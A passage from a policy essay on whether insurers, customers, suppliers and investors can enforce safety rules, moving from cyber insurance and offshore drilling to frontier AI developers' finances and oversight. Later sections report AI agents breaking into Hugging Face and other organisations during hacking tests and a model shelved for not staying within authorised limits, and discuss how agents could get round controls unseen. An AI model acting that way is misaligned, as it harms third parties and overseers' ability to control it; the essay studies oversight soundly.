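Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because all four industries are well-known examples of private enforcement. Suppose 20 industries meet the conditions, but counterparties enforce safety rules in only four of them. A researcher who studied only those four would find the conditions every time and never learn that the conditions usually fail to produce enforcement. The four industries may also share some other feature that explains the enforcement.

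Industries whose counterparties enforced no safety rules help to test the argument. If such an industry met all four conditions, the conditions are not sufficient. If it lacked some of them, its failure fits the argument but does not prove it.

### Why cyber insurers did not inspect

Companies buy cyber insurance against data theft, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other attacks. The market grew after 2002, when California passed a law that made companies tell residents about breaches of their personal data, and customers began to sue. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make it grow faster. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, recount that officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, give discounts to companies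 that used them and update their requirements every year, whereas a government might take many years to pass one rule.

Insurers instead relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, while forgetting that some old accounts don't have it. Most insurers could not tell careful customers from careless ones, so they based premiums on revenue and industry sector.

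Such premiums give a company little reason to improve its security. Suppose a company pays a premium of $100,000 a year, and spending $30,000 on better security would reduce its expected claims by $50,000. If the insurer cut the premium by $40,000 in return, both sides would be $10,000 better off. But an insurer that cannot check whether the company made the improvement will leave the premium at $100,000. If the company made the improvement anyway, it would spend $30,000 and most of the benefit would go to its insurer. In the operator's inequality, the surcharge for poor security is zero, so how much the company would mind paying one makes no difference.

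An insurer that assessed a customer more closely risked losing that customer. Schwarcz and Wolff describe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) how pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light led many insurers to stay with questionnaires.

Insurers also had trouble learning from past attacks. American companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, so they often kept them quiet to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Even insurers' own claims files sometimes left out which safeguards the victim had. The lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations did not always want that information written down, because a plaintiff might use it in court.

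Whatever insurers learned could quickly go out of date, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurance may even have encouraged the attacks. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransom payments by insurers fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increase demand for insurance.

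Cyber insurers also face correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once. A serious fault in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could lead to claims from customers across many countries and industries. Insurers have responded by setting low limits on payouts and excluding events such as attacks by foreign states, which protects the insurers but doesn't make their customers' computers safer.

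### The controls that did spread

Insurers did have some effect on security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s made multi-factor authentication standard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that monitors individual computers for signs of intrusion. Trout also reports that insurers continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, partly through partnerships with cloud providers that already hold much of the information insurers need.

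*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more pessimistic. It says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify what customers do. The two accounts may describe different parts of the problem. An outside scan can find an unpatched internet-facing server, but it reveals little about whether staff would notice an intruder or restore their files from a backup. Trout's employer also has an interest in showing that insurers can learn to monitor technology.

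It is also unclear how many companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway as attacks became more common. A better test would compare companies whose insurers began to require it at renewal with similar companies whose insurers had not yet. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require such controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

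Cyber insurance met only one of the four conditions, loss exposure, reasonably well. Insurers paid for attacks, though they limited their losses through caps and coverage exclusions. They had little concentrated leverage because a customer could choose a rival with an easier questionnaire. Excluding a company from coverage was a weak threat because it could usually operate without cyber insurance. Compliance was hard to observe, although scanning has made parts of it easier to see. The case therefore fits the argument for the four conditions. It also shows that an insurer can make money for years without finding out which customers are careful, as long as its premiums cover its total payouts. Trout reports that cyber insurance is profitable on the whole.

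### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven men died, and the oil spill became the largest in US waters. The industry had had warnings. The national commission lists 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which Gulf operators lost control of a well.

The danger of the work does not fully explain the American record. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies worked in both. Deaths at work are an imperfect guide to the risk of a blowout, but the gap suggests that companies behave differently under different rules and customs.

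Oil companies had no equivalent of INPO. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote the industry's safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The US Department of the Interior then adopted many of these standards as regulations. Federal rules barely covered how to test the cement that seals a well, and API resisted a proposed rule requiring every company to have a full safety management system.

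The commission thought that the industry could create a body like INPO, but saw several obstacles:

- The oil industry ranges from global companies to small independent drillers, while only 26 utilities ran all of the country's reactors.
- Drilling rigs move between sites with different geology and use more varied technology than reactors do.
- Oil companies compete, so an inspector on loan from a rival might learn trade secrets.
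- Executives wanted assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims.

Oil & Gas Journal notes that antitrust is less of a worry for regulated utilities. Fragmentation is a less convincing explanation, because the commission also cites Rees's finding that nuclear utilities were just as isolated from each other before Three Mile Island. Oil companies also depended on each other's reputations, as they learned when the government stopped deepwater drilling after the spill, but few seem to have acted on that risk beforehand.

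Insurers could not make oil companies drill more safely. The largest companies, including BP, could pay for a major accident themselves and did not need an insurer's approval to drill. Smaller companies did need cover, but federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. If a spill caused $10 billion in damages, a company protected by the cap would have paid 0.75 per cent of that, plus the full cost of removing the oil. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or to a breach of federal safety rules, so BP could not count on it. No company had to prove that it could pay anything close to what the spill cost.

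BP's suppliers were closer to the work. One of them, Halliburton, supplied cement for the well after similar mixes had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests. Its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without making sure that the final mix was stable. Halliburton had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out in 2009. The inquiry into that accident found that nobody required or expected Halliburton to do more than follow the operator's instructions. A supplier can therefore have a high p and a q close to zero. It may know about a fault and still do the work because it expects the operator to take responsibility.

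Private leverage over offshore drilling companies was weak, and they gave no sign of expecting a supplier or insurer to refuse them. They shared a reputation, but the law limited what many of them would pay. Inspectors could have visited the rigs, though rigs were harder to visit than nuclear plants. Like cyber insurance, offshore drilling fits the argument because it lacked several of the conditions.

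American nuclear power before 1979 is harder to explain. Owners already had specialist insurers, some liability for each other's accidents and a shared reputation, yet many did no more than the regulator required. Trout accepts that sceptics have a point when they note that the Three Mile Island accident happened at an insured plant. A defender of the four conditions can argue that the owners' liability for each other's accidents was too small to matter, but that doesn't explain why their shared reputation had so little effect until the accident.

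### Why an insurer may leave prevention to others

Even an insurer that can observe its customers may do little to prevent accidents. The legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz, as Trout summarises them, point out that rivals can copy whatever an insurer learns. Suppose ten insurers each have a tenth of a market, and research that costs $3 million would reveal a precaution that saves $10 million a year in claims. The insurer that pays for the research saves $1 million in the first year. By the next year its rivals have read the new requirement in its policies, copied it and cut their premiums, so it has to cut its own and never recovers the remaining $2 million. An insurer with the whole market would save $10 million in the first year, so it would pay for the research.

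Insurers can get round this problem by sharing the cost. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, which no driver would pay for alone. Trout also cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. But where courts judge a company's care by its industry's usual practice, a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep that standard low, because research that raised it would make more of its customers liable.

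Sceptics of regulation by insurance also argue that the accidents insurers prevent are mostly ones that insurance itself would have caused. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year without insurance and 130 once its companies buy cover and take less care. If inspections then bring the number down to 110, insurers can claim to have prevented 20 accidents, but there are still ten more than without insurance. Insurance has a regulatory effect in Trout's sense only if the number falls below 100.

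In Trout's framework, companies may take too little care even without insurance because they couldn't pay the damages they would owe, face pressure from competitors to cut costs, expect the government to rescue them, or are too optimistic about rare disasters. These problems give an insurer room to make things safer. If companies already take enough care, an insurer can only make things worse or leave them unchanged.

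How much of that room an insurer uses depends on four features of the insurance:

- **Policyholders:** Insurers put more effort into a few large companies than into many small customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- **Risk:** Prevention is harder when technology changes quickly, criminals adapt or claims arrive decades after the harm. A possible catastrophe can make an insurer work harder, because it cannot afford to wait for data from past losses.
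- **Insurer:** Mutuals and specialists tend to prevent more losses than general insurers.
- **Market:** With few rivals, an insurer keeps more of the benefit from its own research.

Nuclear insurance does well on most of these features and cyber insurance does badly. Kidnap insurance helps separate the effects of these features, because kidnappers adapt much as hackers do, and a family with insurance may attract higher demands. Researchers whom Trout cites think insurers have kept this problem under control because only a few of them sell the cover. An intelligent adversary therefore doesn't rule out effective insurance, but it makes market structure more important.

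The framework explains cases that scholars already knew about, so it still needs a test on markets whose results are unknown. Studies of pollution insurance offer some support. As Trout reads them, insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution has a weak effect on harm or sometimes increases it.

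### Is law a fifth condition?

Law may be what the successful industries have in common. It can make operators pay for the harm they cause, require them to buy insurance, and give a regulator the power to step in when private pressure fails.

| Industry | Who has to pay | Insurance the law requires | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker vetting | Shipowners, under spill laws | Spill insurance or another guarantee for larger oil cargoes | Port authorities can detain a ship |
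| Card security | Mostly whoever the networks' contracts name | None specific to the card standard | Little direct role in the networks' rules |
| Nuclear power | Plant owners, up to a shared cap | Liability and property insurance | The NRC can shut a plant |
| Ship liability insurance | Shipowners, under international conventions | Cover for oil spills, ships' fuel and wrecks | Ports can detain a ship without a certificate |
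| Cyber insurance | Breached companies, if customers sue | Generally none | Weak, because most incidents went unreported |
| Offshore drilling before 2010 | Operators, often with a $75 million cap on damages | Proof of funds far below the cost of a major spill | The Interior Department, which relied on industry standards |

Card security shows that private enforcement can work without much help from public regulators. Contracts link the networks, banks and merchants, so the networks could move the cost of counterfeit fraud to whoever had not adopted chips. But people who live near a reactor or fish in waters polluted by an oil spill have no contract with the operator. Unless the law makes the operator compensate them, they bear much of the loss themselves, and neither the operator nor its insurer saves money by preventing it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*,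 their comments on a state report about AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue more generally that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are also liable.

Workers' compensation is an encouraging example. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries at work, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed in those years, so we cannot credit insurers with the whole decline.

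But liability can make compliance harder to observe. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to write down what went wrong, as the lawyers in cyber cases understood. Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about how much insurers can achieve, but all three favour laws that require companies to report incidents or safeguards. The US Congress passed such a law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Clear rules on who pays also help, because an insurer that cannot avoid paying by arguing over fault has more reason to prevent accidents.

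Compulsory insurance solves a different problem, which is that some companies could not pay for the harm they might cause. A company with $50 million in assets has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover, since it could never pay a judgment that large. If the law makes it buy the cover, it pays for the risk in advance through its premiums, and the insurer can keep it from operating by refusing cover. Trout cites research finding that such a requirement improved results in oil and gas drilling. The benefit depends on insurers charging careful companies less. A public spill fund that charges every company the same amount per barrel compensates victims but gives a careless company no reason to change.

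After Deepwater Horizon, Congress considered raising the cap on damages to as much as $10 billion. The effort stalled partly because small drillers said they could not afford the premiums. Their objection has some merit, since losing small drillers would reduce competition and leave small oil fields undeveloped. But if a company can stay in business only because somebody else would pay for its worst accident, higher premiums should drive it out.

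These laws work through the four conditions. Liability creates loss exposure, reporting rules make compliance easier to observe, and compulsory insurance gives insurers leverage and makes exclusion credible. Counting law as a fifth condition would therefore be partly double-counting. But a backup regulator adds something the four conditions don't include, because it can act when counterparties see a violation and fail to stop it. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, so a plant manager who ignores INPO has to expect the NRC to step in, and the NRC can close the plant.

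The commission gives two examples of what can happen without that backing. American power companies followed a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after fighting off regulation, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. From 2004, a voluntary programme let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Neither scheme had a strong private enforcer either, so the two cases are better evidence against self-assessment than against enforcement by insurers or customers.

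### When companies may refuse together

The strongest way to enforce a shared safety standard is for companies to jointly refuse to deal with anyone who fails it. Competition law can forbid this even when it permits the standard, because companies could use such a refusal against a rival.

The successful industries get much of the effect of an open boycott without organizing one. Oil companies, merchants' banks and ship liability clubs share information but decide separately whom to refuse. NEIL has no rival insurer to coordinate with.

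The government can also be the one that refuses. The oil under the Gulf's outer continental shelf belongs to the American public, and companies need a federal lease to drill there. The commission pointed out that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of the lease. A company that lost its membership would then lose its access to the oil, and its competitors would not have to agree to shut it out.

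An industry mutual has less freedom to exclude companies. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, and Trout concludes that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a company. A refused company would probably argue that its competitors on the mutual's board wanted it excluded. To answer that, the mutual would need written safety standards, evidence that the company had broken them, and a record of treating its largest members the same way.

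## Who could refuse to deal with a frontier AI developer

Most frontier AI developers disclose too little about their customers and suppliers to show whose refusal would hurt them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, sets out who owns the company and who can vote. Press accounts of the filing cover its customers and suppliers.

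Not all of Anthropic's rivals are in the same position. Google trains its models in its own data centres and pays for them with money from its other businesses, so no cloud company could stop it. OpenAI relies on outside suppliers and investors much as Anthropic does, but has published no comparable accounts. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, a September 2026 Axios report, is based on unnamed sources.

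### Business customers

Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The investment research site Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together supplied 74 per cent of revenue. These customers spent about $2.2 million each on average, or 0.006 per cent of total revenue.

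Anthropic's few largest customers matter far more than the others. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the top five provided about 25 per cent of revenue between January and September 2026, with none above 10 per cent. Anthropic would have to lose about 4,000 large customers of average size to lose as much revenue as those five provide. In 2025 two customers, which Anthropic has not named, accounted for 12 per cent each. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says Anthropic's two largest clients are "widely believed" to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which both also sell it computing power.

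Customers could stop buying quickly because many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes much of its computing bill however little they use, so a small loss of revenue has a large effect on profit. If Anthropic had lost 5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and saved nothing on costs, its operating loss would have more than doubled, from about $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion. But Kahn notes that the company is also trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments. A customer that has signed one can no longer leave cheaply.

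Anthropic's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, growth would soon replace the revenue from an ordinary customer that left, though not from its five largest at once.

Customers do not seem to think they hold the stronger position. CSIS reports, without counting the contracts, that large companies routinely accept liability terms from AI vendors that they would refuse from any other kind of vendor, because few firms sell frontier models and the alternative is to do without one. In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47 per cent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Such a company cannot credibly threaten to leave over a safety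 rule unless it has a second vendor ready, and that vendor may follow the same practices as the first.

When customers push back, it tends to be over price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes growing resistance to the cost of AI among Anthropic's corporate clients. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that customers also want safety, because they prefer models they can understand and control (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). That is plausible for failures that hurt the customer, such as a coding tool deleting a company's files. A bank has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. Trout makes this distinction for industries in general, arguing that markets already press companies to prevent accidents that harm their own customers but do much less about accidents that harm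 everyone else.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

Cloud companies have more leverage than any customer because a developer needs computing power to train and run its models. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion (82 per cent) from four companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* give the figures for each supplier.

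| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Invests in Anthropic? | Has competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | No stake reported | Yes |
| Google | About $111 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | About $31 billion | Yes | Yes |

Amazon and Google also bring Anthropic customers. Their cloud services handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025, and they kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Anthropic would lose less than that share of sales if either stopped selling Claude, since many of those customers could buy from Anthropic directly. Replacing a quarter of its computing power would be harder, because developers book capacity years ahead.

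A supplier has little reason to use this leverage for safety. Amazon's contract with Anthropic is worth about $11 billion a year. If Amazon keeps 30 per cent of that as profit, refusing Anthropic would cost it $3.3 billion a year. If a catastrophe caused by Claude would cost Amazon $50 billion, refusing would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than 6.6 percentage points. It would probably cut the chance by much less, because Anthropic would look for another supplier and carry on. In a severe shortage of computing power, Amazon could resell the capacity and lose almost nothing, so its threat to refuse is most believable then.

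A supplier that owns a stake in the developer would lose more in an accident, but refusing to deal with the developer also costs it more. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, its Anthropic shares would lose value. Such an investor would rather keep supplying the developer and press for safer practices in private.

Competition gives suppliers a motive to refuse that is unrelated to safety. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Google refused to serve Anthropic and cited a failed safety test, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google was genuinely concerned or trying to weaken a rival. Anthropic would find it very hard to survive a joint refusal by all four suppliers, but competition law could forbid such a boycott.

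Chipmakers are further removed from AI developers. Anthropic names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a serious vulnerability, since TSMC makes most of the industry's advanced chips. But TSMC sells to chip designers, which sell to cloud companies. The cloud companies then rent computing power to developers. To punish one developer, TSMC would have to control what its customers' customers do with the chips. Governments can attempt that with export controls, but a manufacturer that tried it alone would mostly lose orders.

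### Investors who have little say

A young company that spends more than it earns needs new money from investors every year, and they can attach conditions to each round. Anthropic has largely left that stage. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company raised another $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November. If an investor now refused to put in more money, it would be a long time before the refusal hurt Anthropic.

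Shareholders cannot easily outvote management either. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. Business partners that own shares hold mainly non-voting ones. This arrangement protects the company equally from shareholder pressure to take more risks or fewer.

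Investors bought shares in Anthropic even though it had told them its products might be catastrophic. The filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, and in September Amodei had urged the whole industry to slow down. Buyers paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that the price rose about 18 per cent on the first day. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon put in a further $26 billion alongside the public sale, so most of the main suppliers are now investors as well. The sale does not prove that investors are indifferent to safety, since some may have trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, but it gave no sign that they would refuse to fund a careless developer.

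### Consumers, app stores and card networks

Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers supply the remaining 26 per cent of revenue, or about $230 each a year. One person who cancels has no effect, and people rarely cancel together over something they cannot see. These customers matter somewhat more than their share of revenue would indicate, because Anthropic counts on people who like Claude at home to ask for it at work.

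App stores and card networks could cut off many consumers at once, although a consumer who can't download the app can still use the website. They couldn't cut off large businesses, which can pay by bank transfer and connect their own software to the model without an app.

Payment companies have shown that they will refuse to serve an AI business. In May 2025, a card processor stopped serving Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them, because the site allowed sexually explicit AI-generated images. Civitai had already tightened its rules, and that month it banned content depicting real people, but it still lost card payments and had to offer other ways to pay. The dispute concerned harm to people, including those whose faces appeared in fake pornography, but not dangerous capabilities, and Civitai does not develop frontier models.

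App stores were more cautious with a frontier developer. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, but both apps stayed. xAI restricted the image tool after protests from governments and the public, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of any private pressure from the stores.

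Anyone could see the images in both cases, so p was high. The responses probably differed because of what each company stood to lose by refusing. A card processor loses little when it drops a small website. Removing X would have angered millions of users and a powerful owner, while Apple and Google could expect the harm to have little consequence for them if they kept X in their stores. Poor safety practices inside a developer are much harder to see than an offensive picture, so a store would have less evidence to act on as well as more to lose.

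### When a government refuses to buy

In the clearest case of a customer excluding a frontier developer, the US government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on how Claude could be used. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits in its terms, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that can also keep a company's products out of defence contractors' work. OpenAI promptly reached an agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked part of the measures.

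The contract itself was worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The label threatened far more revenue because it also affected companies that sell to the government. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second. Losing one of the world's largest buyers did not visibly slow the company, although the court order reduced the harm and sales might have grown faster without the dispute.

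This counts against the idea that a strong buyer will make developers safer. When a government uses its purchases to demand fewer restrictions, a developer that keeps them loses business to a rival that accepts the government's terms. A later government could use the same leverage to support a safety rule.

In the summer of 2026, a US government order stopped Anthropic's most capable models for a time. The order required the company to keep foreign nationals away from them, and Jan Karstens, a technology executive quoted by ITPro, says the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone. He says customers who had planned for the loss of a vendor barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. No private counterparty has shown comparable power over a frontier developer.

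### When the developer refuses, and who can replace it

Developers have been more willing to cut off customers than customers have been to cut off developers. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to stop giving Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It planned to do this because SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, had bought Cursor, not because of safety concerns.

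Such a customer could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models also make a customer's own threat to leave more believable, because it would still have a model if every frontier developer fell short of its standards. But they are less capable. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it ranked ahead of the other open-weight models. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may not notice the gap, but one that competes on the quality of its software may find it too large to accept.

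Switching to an open-weight model does not necessarily make anyone safer. Whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. If a bank drops a frontier developer for failing a safety test and installs an open-weight model that nobody has tested, the frontier developer loses revenue, as it should under private enforcement, but the overall risk may rise.

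Refusing to deal with a developer is also a weaker sanction if the developer has released its model's weights openly. A cloud company can stop hosting a dangerous model, but people who have already downloaded it can run it on other machines. The developer may earn nothing from those users, so cutting them off may not reduce its revenue. Suppliers could still deny the developer the computing power it needs for its next model.

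### What the race adds to the cost of compliance

The cost of compliance, C, was fairly simple for a tanker owner who had to repair a pump. For a frontier developer, the engineering may be the smaller part of C. If a safety rule delays a new model, the developer also loses the sales it would have brought in, and some existing customers may leave if competitors release their own models in the meantime. Trout lists this race for market share among the pressures that lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

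Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about $5.4 billion (47 per cent) more than in the second quarter. Suppose that half of such growth depends on a new model, and that the company keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar after serving customers and paying partners. A three-month delay would then cost about $2.2 billion. Suppose also that customers who account for 5 per cent of sales switch to a rival for a year. At the third quarter's rate of sales and the same margin, that would cost another $2.7 billion. The safety work costs $100 million.

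On the other side of the inequality, V is about $54 billion, or 80 per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate. I assume that a refusal lasts a year, that p is 0.5, and that q is only 0.2, because hardly any counterparty has refused a developer over safety.

| What compliance costs the developer | C | Share of profit the refusing parties must control (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The safety work alone | $0.1 billion | 2 per cent |
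| Safety work and a three-month delay | $2.3 billion | 42 per cent |
| Safety work, delay and customers lost to rivals | $5.0 billion | 92 per cent |

A few large customers could enforce the rule in the first row, but the five largest together could not enforce the second, and no group of customers that could realistically act together could enforce the third. The assumptions are rough, and a developer with a less valuable new model would lose less from delay, but the cost of delay could be many times the cost of the safety work. Only the last $2.7 billion depends on rivals moving ahead, and it would disappear if all developers waited together.

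Anthropic tells investors that slow growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, because it owes so much for computing power. A long pause would slow growth, so a developer's lenders and suppliers may prefer that it keep going.

Anthropic's promises have followed this logic. It had pledged to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety policy. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. thezvi likewise reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

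On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a stronger promise. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. No customer or supplier has a contract that enforces this. Shareholders might sue if the statement proved false and the share price fell, but they would be claiming for their own losses, not for harm to others.

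Some evidence suggests that customers punish a developer that falls behind. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to models that users disliked and a strong new release from OpenAI. Seasonal demand may also have contributed, and Anthropic still grew 47 per cent in those three months. But if customers respond this quickly to quality, a developer has good reason to fear a delay.

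### Who asked for the pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless paused some of their work several times in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably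 stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

According to the companies' announcements and the main press reports, the incidents and internal tests led to these decisions. They do not mention a customer threatening to leave, an insurer threatening to withdraw cover or an investor demanding a halt. Such pressure could have stayed private, or a developer might have acted early because it expected it. But if counterparties had forced the pauses, one would expect some sign of it, such as a large customer suspending its contract until OpenAI explained what had happened. Anthropic's share filing mentions another delay, to the training of a powerful new model, which The Indian Express reports was due to security concerns.

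Regulators are a more likely outside influence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had reportedly begun looking into several developers before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. A Senate inquiry into OpenAI followed in September, too late to explain the first pause. The developers also had their own reasons. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, and it has learned that it does not fully control its product.

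The incidents made caution worth more to the developers themselves, which lowered the net C in the inequality without changing p, q or s. OpenAI's competitive position may have lowered it further. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, only weeks before it shelved the successor, so it could wait without offering customers an outdated product. A developer that was behind its competitors would have lost more by being equally cautious.

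## What outsiders can see of a frontier AI developer's safety practices

Before demanding one of the pauses of 2026, a customer or insurer would have had to know what was going wrong inside the developer. A developer, like a merchant that handles card data, can pass an assessment and then let its practices slip, or follow a standard that does not prevent accidents. Even during a visit, an inspector may struggle to establish the facts.

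| Practice | What an outsider can confirm | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | That the developer released one, and when | What the developer left out |
| Security controls | That a control exists, such as a block on an agent's internet access | Whether an agent or an intruder can get round it |
| Incident notices | That the developer sent one, and when | Incidents that the developer missed or kept quiet |
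| Training decisions | Little beyond the developer's own account | What warning signs staff saw and what they did about them |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Little without access to the company's systems | What the agents may do and how closely staff watch them |
| Safeguards against misuse | That the model refuses the requests an inspector tries | Whether a request that nobody tried would succeed |

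Reports, controls and notices are easy to check because two inspectors looking at the same document or setting should agree on it. Training decisions are harder to check because they depend on judgment. If a contract requires a developer to stop training a model that tries to deceive its overseers, an inspector can confirm that the company has such a rule. But to tell whether staff followed it, the inspector has to know what the model did, how staff interpreted it and whether their interpretation was reasonable.

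An evaluator's findings affect p, the chance that a counterparty sees a violation, only if they reach a counterparty. An oil company can buy the inspection report on a tanker, but an AI developer's evaluator may have to keep the most important findings confidential. In the earlier example of a three-month delay to a new model, p was 0.5 and the refusing parties had to control 42 per cent of the developer's profit. If evaluators detect half of all violations but only half of those findings reach the refusing parties, p falls to 0.25 and the required share doubles to 84 per cent.

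### What a customer or insurer can read or commission

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran, the faults it found and the safeguards it added. Outside evaluators also test models. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A company that sells or uses AI agents can seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works.

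| Source | Who pays | What the evaluator has access to | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Everything, since the developer's own staff write it | The published text |
| METR | Its donors | Varies from a model alone to internal data and staff | A report, sometimes with redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Models, sometimes before release | The results it chooses to publish |
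| AIUC-1 audit | The company that wants the certificate | The agent, its code, its configuration and its logs | A badge, and the full report if the company shares it |

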